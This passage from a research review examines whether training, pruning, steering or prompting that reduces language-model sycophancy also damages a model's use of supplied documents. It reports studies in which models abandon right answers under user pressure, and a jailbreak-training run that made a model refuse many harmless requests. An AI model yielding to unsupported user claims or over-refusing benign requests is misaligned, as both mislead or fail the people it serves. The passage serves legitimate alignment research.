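Shapira and colleagues also repeated the whole selection with 512 conversations in which a model followed a reliable source. None of the conversations included a user's opinion. If sycophancy and updating used separate weights, the new selection of 1,000 should have included almost none of the original 1,000.

| Selections compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
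|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, repeated with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Sycophancy and factual recall | 1.0% | 0.7% |

About a third of the weights appeared in both selections. Two random selections of 1,000 from several billion weights would almost never share even one, so this is strong evidence that the two behaviours share some internal parts. The comparison with factual recall, which used trivia questions without any added claim, makes it unlikely that the shared weights merely help to retrieve facts.

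But an overlap of a third is well below the 70% to 85% that the researchers got by repeating the same selection. Even after allowing for that variation, more than half of the sycophancy weights did not appear in the selection for sources. Some of these could be specific to users, in which case a more careful intervention could be possible.

They could also be specific to something less interesting, such as wording. The sycophancy selection mixed cases where the user endorsed an answer with cases where the user only expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues found that Llama relies on partly different heads when a user challenges it without giving a reason than when a user states an opinion. Heads selected using only users' suggestions might therefore only partly overlap with heads selected using only users' doubts. Without measuring that overlap, it's hard to tell whether an overlap of a third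 is low for two behaviours that share a mechanism.

The overlap may also be too high because both selections used multiple-choice questions with a sentence about one of the options, while the control used trivia questions without options. Weights that link a sentence about option B to the letter B would appear in both selections but not in the control. The multiple-choice questions in the preservation set had no such sentence, so they may not have protected the model's ability to make that link.

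Adding examples of warranted updating to the preservation set could settle whether useful user-specific weights exist, because the selection would then avoid weights needed for such updating. If pruning the 1,000 weights chosen this way still reduced yielding, and the model responded to sources as before, the two behaviours would be separable in practice even though they share some weights. A cruder test would be to prune only the weights that the source selection did not pick.

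### Shared neurons, heads and directions

Ma and colleagues searched four small open models for components that serve both behaviours, using the two-turn test in which a user either presses a wrong answer or supplies a reference note. They looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in the prompt, and at *MLP neurons*, which process information within a single position.

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take far too long, so they used *attribution patching*, which estimates what activation patching would find. They first defined a margin, m, as the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's. The contribution of a component with activation a is then approximately

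contribution ≈ (a with the follow-up message − a without it) × ∂m/∂a

The first factor is how much the follow-up message changes the component, and the second is how strongly the component affects the margin. For yielding, the researchers averaged this over questions where the model first answered correctly and the user then disputed the answer. For updating, they used questions where the model first answered incorrectly and a note then corrected it.

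On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 of 50. Chance can't explain the overlap in neurons, because even the smallest of these models has about 229,000 of them. Chance explains a little more of the overlap in heads, because Gemma-3-4B has only 272, so two random sets of 50 would share about nine.

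Ma and colleagues checked that the chosen components mattered by copying those components' activations from a run with a follow-up message into a run without one. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people, places and works, the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect, while random sets of the same size reproduced almost none. They acknowledge that this confirms each set matters for its own behaviour but doesn't show that the two behaviours share a mechanism. The rankings also ignore the direction of a contribution, so a neuron that suppresses the user's answer can rank as highly as one that promotes it.

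The researchers also computed a steering direction for each behaviour by averaging the change in the model's activations after the follow-up message. The cosine similarity between the yielding and updating directions, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across the 16 combinations of model and dataset. If this similarity reflected a common cause, subtracting the yielding direction from the archive's assistant would also weaken updating.

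However, the researchers measured both directions against a run that had no second turn at all. Any second message, even "Please answer again", would change the model's activations, and that change is part of both directions. Let t be the change that any follow-up causes, p the further change from pressure and e the further change from evidence. The two directions are then t + p and t + e. If t, p and e are unrelated to one another and p and e are equally long,

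cosine similarity = |t|² / (|t|² + |p|²)

The similarity reaches 0.6, a typical value in these experiments, when t is about 1.2 times as long as p, so the published figure could arise even if pressure and evidence had nothing in common. A similarity of 0.84 would require t to be about 2.3 times as long as p, which is less plausible but possible.

The same objection applies to the lists of neurons and heads, because the first factor in the attribution formula also compares a run with a follow-up to a run without one. A neutral second message would have been a proper baseline, but none of the study's four conditions includes one. This problem affects the pruning experiment less, because half of its sycophantic conversations and all of the prompts behind the log-odds table had only one turn.

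### Where the two behaviours meet

Even a correctly measured overlap may not show whether a developer can block sycophancy without weakening faithfulness to the passage. Suppose one group of attention heads brings forward the visitor's 1902, another group brings forward 1881 from the passage, and both feed the same later heads, which select the year that the model writes. A comparison of important components would find plenty of overlap, yet a developer could block the first group and the passage's year would still reach the later heads. If the two behaviours also share the early heads, which bring forward any year that the prompt asserts, blocking those heads would block the passage's year too.

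Some of the overlap that Ma and colleagues found almost certainly comes from neurons that help produce the output rather than read the supplied document. In three of the four models, the largest concentration of the top 200 neurons on TruthfulQA is in the final layer. Neurons there act just before the model chooses its next word, which is too late to read a document. Many of the other shared neurons are in the middle layers, where they could serve either function.

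The differences between datasets also suggest that part of the overlap comes from parts of the model that choose among listed options. PopQA is the only one of the four datasets that asks open questions, while the others ask the model to choose among options or between true and false. In all four models, PopQA has the lowest overlap of neurons and the lowest cosine similarity. In Qwen3-8B, for example, yielding and updating share 38% of their top 50 neurons on PopQA and between 64% and 74% on the other datasets. PopQA also differs from the others in subject matter, which could explain some of the gap. Its notes are opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, so it is the closest of the four to the archive's situation.

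Sun and colleagues found decision heads, which copy whichever option they attend to. These heads are a clear example of an output component that different behaviours share. The output of the main one in Llama-3 falls into four clusters, one per option, and when persuasion succeeds, it jumps from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's. The same clusters appear when the prompt contains no persuasion, so this head is presumably involved whether the model yields to a user, follows a document or answers from memory.

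Other kinds of misleading text seem to act through the same attention heads as a user's opinion. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested a user's suggested answer and three other kinds: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label. In each of three models, they identified the eight heads that individually restored the most right answers when reset to their state without the misleading text, then reset all eight together. This restored 69% to 92% of the answers that the model had changed, counting all four kinds of text together, while random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

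The shared heads also work for kinds of text that weren't used to choose them. In the two models where the researchers tested this, heads chosen without one kind of text still restored 60% to 98% of the answers that this kind had changed. The strongest heads in their Llama and OLMo models are also in the same positions as the decision heads that Sun and colleagues identified.

Bare challenges partly involve the same kinds of heads. When a user disputed a correct answer in a second turn, resetting those kinds of heads restored 75% of the abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the whole effect came from heads that mostly attend to something other than the suggested option's letter. The challenge may therefore take a partly different route through the model, as Chen and colleagues found, but still reach some of the same heads.

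However, these heads play only a modest role when the model answers in its own words. Many of the parts the model uses for all four kinds of text may be there to choose an answer letter, which the archive's assistant seldom has to do.

Even if sycophancy and faithfulness to documents share a final stage of processing, differences between sources may persist there. In the medical questions that Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen studied, the speaker's authority still made a difference at a late layer, so information about the speaker must have reached that layer or influenced what reached it.

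The weights that Shapira and colleagues pruned are probably not part of the general machinery for selecting answers. Disabling that machinery should have lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but Llama's score on MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, rose slightly, from 57.0% to 57.7%. The weights are also unlikely to handle all reading of the prompt, since the pruned model could still learn made-up labels from it. The most natural interpretation is that they help a claim about the answer override the answer the model already favours. If the model uses the same step to replace 1874 with 1881 after reading a passage, pruning would make it less likely to accept documents that contradict its memory, while largely sparing plain reading. This is an inference from one-line claims, but an archive should worry about this outcome most, because tests with unedited documents would not detect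 it.

Blocking a claim before it reaches any shared parts avoids some of these problems. Gupta and colleagues reduced a model's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal strength. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75% of the wrong answers that the suggestion had added, but also 76% of the accuracy gained when the suggestion was right. A smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B gave 85% and 60%. The researchers regard this as a weakness, since the method suppresses right and wrong suggestions alike. It matters less for a document assistant, because a user's unsupported guess is no better as evidence when it happens to be correct, and the model's attention to the supplied passage, which is separate text, need not change.

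### The machinery for using documents

Research on conflicts between documents and memory has revealed much about how models use supplied documents. The experiments test a supplied text against what a model remembers, but no user asserts a third answer, so they can't show whether deference to users and document use rely on the same internal parts. They do indicate what a developer would need to protect to keep a model faithful to documents.

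An early account, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), describes two kinds of attention head in later layers: "memory heads", which promote the remembered answer, and "context heads", which promote the one in the prompt. Pruning one kind or the other made models rely more on memory (by 44.0%) or more on the supplied text (by 38.5%).

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) found a similar division with more realistic texts. They gave three models, including Llama-3-8B, short passages in which they had altered the answer, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a run on an unrelated passage. Replacing about ten heads was enough to make the altered answer very unlikely. When the models answered from memory, they had to replace more than 30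 heads to get a comparable effect, and the two groups of heads had little overlap.

The contrast may be sharper than it would be if the passage and the models' memory disagreed. To make the models answer from memory, the researchers replaced the answer in the passage with something meaningless, such as a dash, so the passage contained no competing answer.

A few of the heads for answering from a passage attend so strongly to the words containing the answer that the researchers could use a single head to show which part of a passage an answer came from. These heads kept attending to those words even when the model answered from memory. So the assistant may find 1881 in the archive's passage and still write 1874. In that case the failure occurs after reading, at about the stage where the pruned weights seem to operate.

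Later work suggests that heads may not have fixed jobs. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues for *superposition*, in which the same head contributes to the use of both memory and context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises this line of research as showing that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. These findings are a reason to be cautious about any list of "opinion heads" too. The heads Chen and colleagues identified were stable across several phrasings of an opinion, but they may not keep the same role once a passage is in the prompt.

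*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that in models that are good at switching between context and memory on request, a single dimension of the activations largely determines which one they follow. If a visitor's remark also counts as context, moving the model along that dimension would change its response to both the remark and the passage. A team could easily test this by shifting the model towards context and asking the lighthouse question with the visitor's claim of 1902 in the prompt but not the passage. If the model repeated 1902 more often, the two behaviours would share a control as well as some components.

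Of these studies, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) has the most useful method. Gupta and Gupta found facts that a model could recall, then supplied a text that contradicted them and recorded which answer the model gave. This directly tests whether the model follows the text over its memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they disabled each attention head in turn and identified the eight that mattered most for following the text. None of them was among the top eight for recalling facts.

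Because lists of important heads can overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, the researchers also disabled the heads for each task and measured the damage to the other. Disabling the eight heads for following the text lowered the model's preference for the text's answer in the conflict task by 6.76 logits and reversed it on 84% of items, but lowered its preference for the right answer in the recall task by only 0.35 logits. Disabling the recall heads lowered these preferences by 6.79 logits in the recall task and 1.90 in the conflict task.

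By this standard, counting shared neurons and heads, as Ma and colleagues did, is fairly weak evidence. The pruning experiment is stronger because it removed weights chosen for yielding and measured the damage to updating, but it tested only one direction. The reverse test would prune the weights selected from reliable sources and measure how much less the model yields to users. As the recall example shows, the damage in the two directions can be quite unequal.

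The pruning test should be easy to extend to documents, because Shapira and colleagues and Gupta and Gupta both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A team could zero the same 1,000 weights and measure how often the model still follows a text that contradicts its memory. If that rate held steady while yielding fell from 51% to 29%, pruning would impair updating only on bare claims, and the archive could prune its assistant with little risk to how faithfully it follows passages. If the rate fell about as far as yielding did, the assistant would be more stubborn but no better at distinguishing the archive's documents from visitors' claims.

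## Whether training against user pressure costs the use of evidence

A developer who wants a less sycophantic assistant is more likely to train it than to prune it. Training on examples of both behaviours could in principle teach a model to resist the visitor's claim of 1902 and still accept the 1881 given in the passage, even if many of the same components contribute to both. Ma and colleagues tested this in four small open models. They trained each one to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both, then measured yielding to pressure and updating on evidence separately.

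### The two-turn test and its notes

In this test, a model yields if it gives up a right first answer when the user names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" It updates if it corrects a wrong first answer after reading a short reference note. The questions come from four datasets, and what a model has to do with the notes varies considerably.

| Dataset | Task | Note | Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B yields | Llama-3.1-8B updates |
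|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, four options | Sentences from Wikipedia | 120 | 43.7% | 15.6% |
| PopQA | Lesser-known people, places and works, no options | Opening of a Wikipedia article | 1,000 | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| EX-FEVER | Judging a claim true or false | Written explanation | 1,000 | 91.2% | 79.9% |
| AQuA | Algebra problems, five options | Worked solution | 247 | 87.1% | 79.8% |

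The rates were measured before training, on a separate set of calibration questions that also supplied the training examples. Updating is low on TruthfulQA, probably because some notes leave the last step of the reasoning to the model. For example, one question asks for the smallest country of at least one square mile. The note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model has to work out that Monaco is too small.

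For the main experiment, the researchers used DPO on pairs of replies built from each model's own behaviour. In *anti-pressure* pairs, the better reply keeps a right answer when the user pushes back. In *evidence* pairs, the better reply adopts the right answer after reading a note. The researchers also trained a third version of each model on both sets.

The better reply in each anti-pressure pair was apparently one that the model already gave, and training reinforced it. Llama-3.1 had 336 of these pairs and, according to the published rates, kept its right answer under pressure on about 336 calibration questions. The other three models' totals match almost as closely. If the pairs were chosen this way, only about 55 of Llama's came from EX-FEVER, where it rarely resisted pressure.

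### Llama-3.1 after training

The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama-3.1's yielding and updating on the test questions. A good intervention lowers yielding and raises updating.

| Dataset | Anti-pressure: yielding | Anti-pressure: updating | Evidence: yielding | Evidence: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | +20.7 | +7.8 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
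| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −26.4 | +11.5 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | +4.2 | −12.5 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.7 | +15.0 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training did more harm than good, though a developer who measured only yielding would have counted it as a success. Assuming the test questions resemble the calibration questions, yielding to user pressure fell from about 91% to 58%, but updating on evidence fell from about 80% to 26%. Selectivity dropped by 20.8 points.

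The same trained model did much better on PopQA. It yielded to pressure far less and also updated on evidence more often, so its selectivity rose by 51.5 points. Learning to resist pressure therefore doesn't always make a model worse at using evidence, and the outcome depends heavily on the kind of question.

Training on both sets of examples was the best of the three options. It reduced yielding and increased updating on three of the four datasets, though the 0.9-point gain on EX-FEVER is too small to mean much, and joint training is better described as preventing the loss there. It failed on AQuA, where the model accepted more worked solutions but also gave in to users more often.

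Evidence training alone made Llama more likely to yield to user pressure on three datasets, most of all on TruthfulQA, but much less likely on PopQA.

### Counting trade-offs on small test sets

Ma and colleagues count an anti-pressure run as a success if yielding falls at all, and as a trade-off if it succeeds but updating gets worse. They measure updating with the plain note and with the same text presented as the user's belief, and a drop in either counts as worse updating. By these rules, DPO on anti-pressure pairs succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a trade-off in nine of the 12.

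The rules have no minimum size for a change, so a 3.0-point fall in updating on the user's version of the note is enough for Llama-3.1's result on TruthfulQA to count as a trade-off. Only the questions that Llama first got wrong, about 67 of the 120 in the test, can show updating, so three points is about two questions. At an updating rate of 16%, random variation alone gives a margin of error of about nine points either way.

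EX-FEVER and PopQA give firmer results. Llama's updating rate on EX-FEVER was measured on roughly 370 questions, with a margin of error of about four points, so the 53.7-point drop can't be sampling error. AQuA is in between, with about 95 questions for updating, and its 18.3-point loss is probably real.

Under the different rule for joint runs, a run counts as a trade-off if at least one measure improves and at least one gets worse. This happened in seven of 16 DPO runs. Gemma-3-4B's only joint trade-off came from a fall of 0.5 points in updating on EX-FEVER, or about two questions. A run that made every measure worse would not count, so the number of trade-offs is a poor guide to how much damage training did.

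Training also changes the model's first answers. After anti-pressure training, Llama's accuracy on the plain question rose by 7.8 points on PopQA and fell by 7.1 points on EX-FEVER. Because the first answers determine which questions count toward each rate, the rates before and after training cover slightly different questions, which is another reason to disregard small differences.

### Where updating fell

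Ma and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning, using only the better reply from each pair. The table shows how anti-pressure training with each method changed the other models' updating on the plain note, and where the losses were concentrated.

| Model | PopQA, DPO | PopQA, fine-tuning | EX-FEVER, DPO | EX-FEVER, fine-tuning | AQuA, DPO | AQuA, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.6 | +1.3 | −53.7 | −9.5 | −18.3 | +1.1 |
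| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.0 | −2.8 | −18.1 | −30.4 | −18.7 | −14.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −3.4 | +0.1 | −5.2 | −4.8 | +1.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.3 | −0.9 | −6.3 | +1.9 | −1.7 | −6.0 |

On PopQA, updating on evidence hardly fell in any model. In the two Llama models and Gemma, yielding to user pressure on this dataset fell by 28 to 42 points after DPO and by 19 to 30 after fine-tuning. PopQA is the dataset closest to the archive's work, so this is the study's most encouraging result for a team with a document assistant.

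The large losses are on EX-FEVER and AQuA. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that reversed its answer after every follow-up message would score 100% on both yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. Llama-3.1 was close to this before training. Some of its apparent updating may have been reversal with little reading of the explanation, and anti-pressure training may have mostly reduced that reversal. A control in which the model receives an irrelevant note would show how much of the updating was reversal. On PopQA, a model can't arrive at the right name just by abandoning its answer.

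This explanation doesn't cover AQuA. Its questions have five options, so a model that switched at random from a wrong answer would pick the right one only a quarter of the time. An updating rate of 80% must therefore come mostly from reading the solution. After DPO, both Llama models accepted these solutions considerably less often. Even on EX-FEVER, a trained model that rejects three-quarters of the explanations that could correct it is a poor assistant, however it behaved before training.

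Joint training includes examples of good updating, but these did not always protect a model's use of evidence. After joint DPO, Gemma yielded to pressure less on all four datasets, by 6.5 to 18.4 points, and its updating on the plain note changed by between −0.5 and +3.9 points. Llama-3.2's updating fell by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER and 17.7 points on AQuA, although its training set contained 986 evidence pairs and only 233 anti-pressure pairs.

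The oddest result is that anti-pressure training with DPO made Qwen3-8B yield more often on every dataset, by 12.6 points on TruthfulQA, 17.4 on PopQA, 4.5 on EX-FEVER and 9.9 on AQuA. Before training, it yielded only 17.1% of the time on average, so it had little room to improve, and its 1,006 anti-pressure pairs apparently reinforced what it already did. That explains why it didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

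DPO's objective suggests one possible reason. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (g₁ − g₂))

where g₁ is the logarithm of the better reply's new probability divided by its original one, g₂ is the same for the worse reply, β sets the scale, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Only the gap between g₁ and g₂ matters. Both replies can become less likely, provided the worse one falls further, and some third answer then gains. Any wrong second answer counts as yielding. Consistent with this, the smallest increase was on EX-FEVER, where there is no third answer. Fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the better reply, lowered Qwen3's yielding on three datasets, although the change on PopQA was just 0.3 points. On AQuA yielding rose by 10.8 points.

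However, fine-tuning wasn't generally less damaging than DPO. It succeeded in 13 of the 16 anti-pressure runs, with nine trade-offs by the researchers' rules, and it harmed Llama-3.2's updating on EX-FEVER more than DPO did.

All of these notes support the true answer, and the researchers state that their set-up excludes false or conflicting evidence. Their results don't cover the archive's hardest case, where a passage contradicts what the model firmly remembers or what the visitor says. The models' memories of PopQA's obscure subjects are probably weak.

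### When the user supplies the evidence

People often bring evidence to an assistant themselves. A visitor might copy out the text of the plaque over the lighthouse door. To test this, Ma and colleagues kept each note's content but introduced it with "I think" in place of "Here is a reference note". Before any training, all four models updated less often on average:

| Model | Reference note | Same content as the user's belief |
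|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The drop was largest on EX-FEVER, where Qwen3's rate fell from 81.2% to 45.6%. On TruthfulQA, updating rose slightly. If the models were mainly deferring to the user, they should have accepted the user's version more readily, so the averages fit better with the view that models weigh claims by their apparent support. But the new wording also adds a hedge and removes the label "reference note", so the change of speaker may not be the only cause.

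Some of the training made this worse. After anti-pressure DPO, Llama-3.1's updating on AQuA fell by 18.3 points when the worked solution came as a note and by 53.2 when it came as the user's belief. Gemma's updating on PopQA fell by 3.4 points in the note condition and 15.7 in the user-belief condition. These models seem to have partly learned to discount whatever a user asserts, including explanations they could have checked. An archive that expects visitors to paste in useful material should test how its model uses that material separately from how it uses retrieved passages.

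### What synthetic opinions teach

The examples used in training determine which rules a model could learn. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early method, which tried to teach models that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion. The researchers built true and false claims from 17 public language datasets, for instance that "this movie is great" is or is not positive sentiment. An invented user, with a name, an age and a university post, then agreed or disagreed with the claim. The right reply depended only on whether the claim was true. Since the user was sometimes right, a model that always disagreed would do badly in training.

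They also removed every claim that the model misjudged without a user's opinion in the prompt. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right replies look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random. Google's Flan-PaLM-62B resisted users' false arithmetic almost perfectly after training on the filtered claims, but behaved unpredictably when trained without the filter. The smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, agreed with every false sum even with the filter.

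Scores on two broad tests of ability, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, did not fall. But the arithmetic test contained only false sums, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have passed. Wei and colleagues tried to add true sums and found that the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them as true even when the prompt contained no user opinion.

The filter leaves only training examples where the model's own judgment is right and the user's opinion adds nothing, so the model always does best by trusting its own judgment. Many of the claims concern a sentence quoted in the prompt, which gives the model some practice in plain reading, but no example supplies a text that should overrule the model's memory. The published tests don't show whether the recipe makes the model update less on evidence in practice.

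The timing of such training may also limit its effect, since the three models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* were already sycophantic before preference training. The researchers also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a sycophancy direction in each model, and the highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. They recommend selecting data more carefully throughout training. One advantage for a document assistant is that removing examples of models giving in to users doesn't require teaching the model to ignore anything in its prompt.

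### Whether consistency training could teach a model to ignore documents

Consistency training does teach a model to ignore something. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two versions. The first, *bias-augmented consistency training*, fine-tunes the model to repeat its own plain answer despite a user's wrong preference. The second, *activation consistency training*, works on the model's internal activations instead of its replies. It minimises

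loss = average of ‖h(with opinion) − h₀(without opinion)‖²

where h is the trained model's activation at a given layer and position, h₀ is the original model's, and the average covers every layer and the stretch of words that ends both prompts.

Both versions worked on most models. The share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with the first version and 80.1% with the second, and its MMLU score rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already avoided 86.0% of wrong suggestions, improved to 89.2% with the first version and barely changed with the second. DPO reduced its figure to 73.0%, so preference training made a fairly resistant model more sycophantic, as it had with Qwen3.

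The tests use multiple-choice questions without supplied documents, so any effect on document use is an inference. The difficulty is that several rules fit the training examples equally well:

| Rule the model might learn | Answer to the lighthouse question with a passage that gives 1881 |
|---|---|
| Ignore users' unsupported opinions | 1881 |
| Ignore any sentence that asserts an answer | Probably 1874 |
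| Answer as if the question stood alone | 1874 |

The only text added in training is a user's opinion, so all three produce the same answer and the loss does not favor the first.

Activation training may be the riskier of the two methods for a model's use of documents. In the published example, the user's opinion comes before the question, so the prompts with and without it both end with the question and its options. The training makes the model's activations on those words resemble the ones it would have had if nothing had come before them. In a typical document assistant, the passage also comes before the question, and some of its content may reach the answer through the activations on the question. The model wouldn't necessarily lose that content, because the final position can still attend to the passage directly.

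The researchers warn that models might generalise wrongly and ignore too much. Their jailbreak experiments, in which they trained models to refuse harmful requests hidden in elaborate prompts, provide a partial example. The reply-based version cut successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers attribute part of this drop to how they selected the final model and expect a better mix of data to fix it. The drop still shows that the model learned a broader rule than its developers intended.

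There are also reasons to expect the models to learn a narrower rule. They can already distinguish an opinion from a passage to some extent, and fine-tuning often makes small changes to existing behaviour before it creates new behaviour. Ma and colleagues' PopQA results show that training on opinions can leave a model's use of an encyclopedia paragraph almost intact.

A developer could avoid most of the ambiguity by putting passages in the training prompts. In one kind of pair, both prompts would contain the passage and the lighthouse question, but only one would include the visitor's claim of 1902. The target would be the model's answer to the prompt without that claim. If that answer is 1881, the model learns to ignore the visitor while using the passage. The developer would also need examples in which the passage is the added text and the target is the passage's answer, because training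 for consistency alone can't teach a model to use a passage it already ignores.

### Training that keeps valid corrections

Researchers have paid more attention to a related side effect, where a model trained against sycophancy rejects users who are right. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found a severe case in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They first fine-tuned two models on examples where the user's opinion was misleading and the right reply resisted it. They then trained separate copies on a mix of misleading and corrective opinions, teaching them to describe the image and consider whether the user was misleading or correcting them before answering.

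| Model | Training | Gives up a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Misleading opinions only | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Mixed, with reflection | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Misleading opinions only | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mixed, with reflection | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated sycophancy, but it did so by making the models rarely change their answers at all. The reflective version preserved much more of their ability to accept corrections, but improved their judgment only modestly. The gap between the last two columns grew from 21 to 25 points in Qwen2-VL and shrank from 22 to 19 in LLaVA. When Pi and colleagues removed the reflection step from Qwen2-VL's training, the model accepted only 10.2% of corrections. Apparently, mixed examples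 alone were not enough, and the model had to learn to examine the opinion before answering.

An image is somewhat like a document because both are supplied evidence that a user may contradict. When text descriptions containing the answer replaced some of the images, the untrained models changed their answers less often. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate fell from 8.7% to 2.1%. The results for the trained models use images, so they don't show whether training against misleading opinions would change how a model treats a supplied text.

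Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, took a different approach, training models to reason their way to the right answer. Their method, SMART, first searches through many possible chains of reasoning, branching more where the model is uncertain. It then rewards each step by

progress = uncertainty about the right answer before the step − uncertainty after it

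and adds a further reward if the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning makes chains with high total reward more likely.

One test of stubbornness used 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly, with the user then tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models trained on synthetic data like that of Wei and colleagues accepted only 27% to 47% of these suggestions. Models trained with SMART accepted 65% to 80%, although accepting corrections was not a specific aim of their training. The SMART models also resisted users' errors well. Before SMART training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 11.5% when the user's question contained an error. After training, its accuracy on such questions was 50.3%.

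SMART probably has the best combination of resistance and openness among these recipes, but that may not carry over to documents. The user's right and wrong suggestions contain no evidence, so a model can tell which are right only from what it learned in earlier training. SMART could therefore make a model better at judging users' suggestions but worse at following a document that contradicts what it learned earlier. Beigi and colleagues tested general ability on code, mathematics and general knowledge, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

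Released assistants also differ in this kind of judgment. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven widely used ones on 600 multiple-choice questions in eight subject areas. The benchmark applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and a specific wrong suggestion) and separately measures *correction selectivity*, the ability to accept right suggestions while rejecting wrong ones. Assistants that readily changed their answers were not always selective. The suggestions again come without supporting text, so a high score would not show that an assistant uses its documents.

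A poorly chosen score could also teach a model to reject valid corrections. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 answer changes flagged under SycEval's procedure and judged nine to be valid corrections. A developer who trained a model to avoid every flagged change would also penalise it for accepting such corrections. To protect document use, the developer would also need to include supplied passages, some of them contradicting what the model remembers, in both the training examples and the test.

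## Whether prompts and steering can treat the user and the document differently

A team that cannot retrain its model can still add an instruction to the prompt or, if it runs the model on its own machines, steer the model's activations or attention. Both methods are easy to undo. Both also act on a particular prompt, where the visitor's remark and the archive's passage are separate pieces of text, so in principle the team could weaken the influence of one and leave the other alone.

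### Instructions that mention only the user

Shapira and colleagues tested two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The *reflective* prompt tells the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. The *assertive* prompt tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer just because the user pushes back. Neither prompt mentions textbooks, experts or tools, so a model that followed the wording exactly would discount only users' claims.

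Both prompts also made models less likely to adopt answers from sources described as reliable. Steering had the same effect in the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Interventions that reduced the user's influence more also tended to reduce the source's influence more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

These correlations come from few cases, since the researchers tried two prompts on four commercial models and three interventions on two open ones. They also don't show how large the two reductions were, so sources may have lost less influence than users did. But they make it unlikely that the prompts affected only users' influence.

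The reflective prompt was the most effective of the three interventions on Llama-3.1-8B, and it had a high cost:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.0% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 21.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% | 45.0% |

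The last three tests contain no user opinion to resist, yet the model still lost accuracy. The drop on TriviaQA reflects worse recall rather than worse reading. BoolQ is closer to document work, but as with the pruning results, it is unclear whether the prompts included its passages. Some of the lost accuracy may be superficial, because a model told to point out whatever seems wrong or uncertain may add comments that an automatic grader can't score.

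The benefit also varied between models and kinds of pressure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reflective prompt lowered yielding only from 51.3% to 48.3%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 39.6% to 22.4%. In Llama, the same prompt lowered yielding from 57.7% to 4.3% when the user merely wished for a particular answer, but only from 89.7% to 79.2% when the user argued for one.

### A benchmark with both kinds of text

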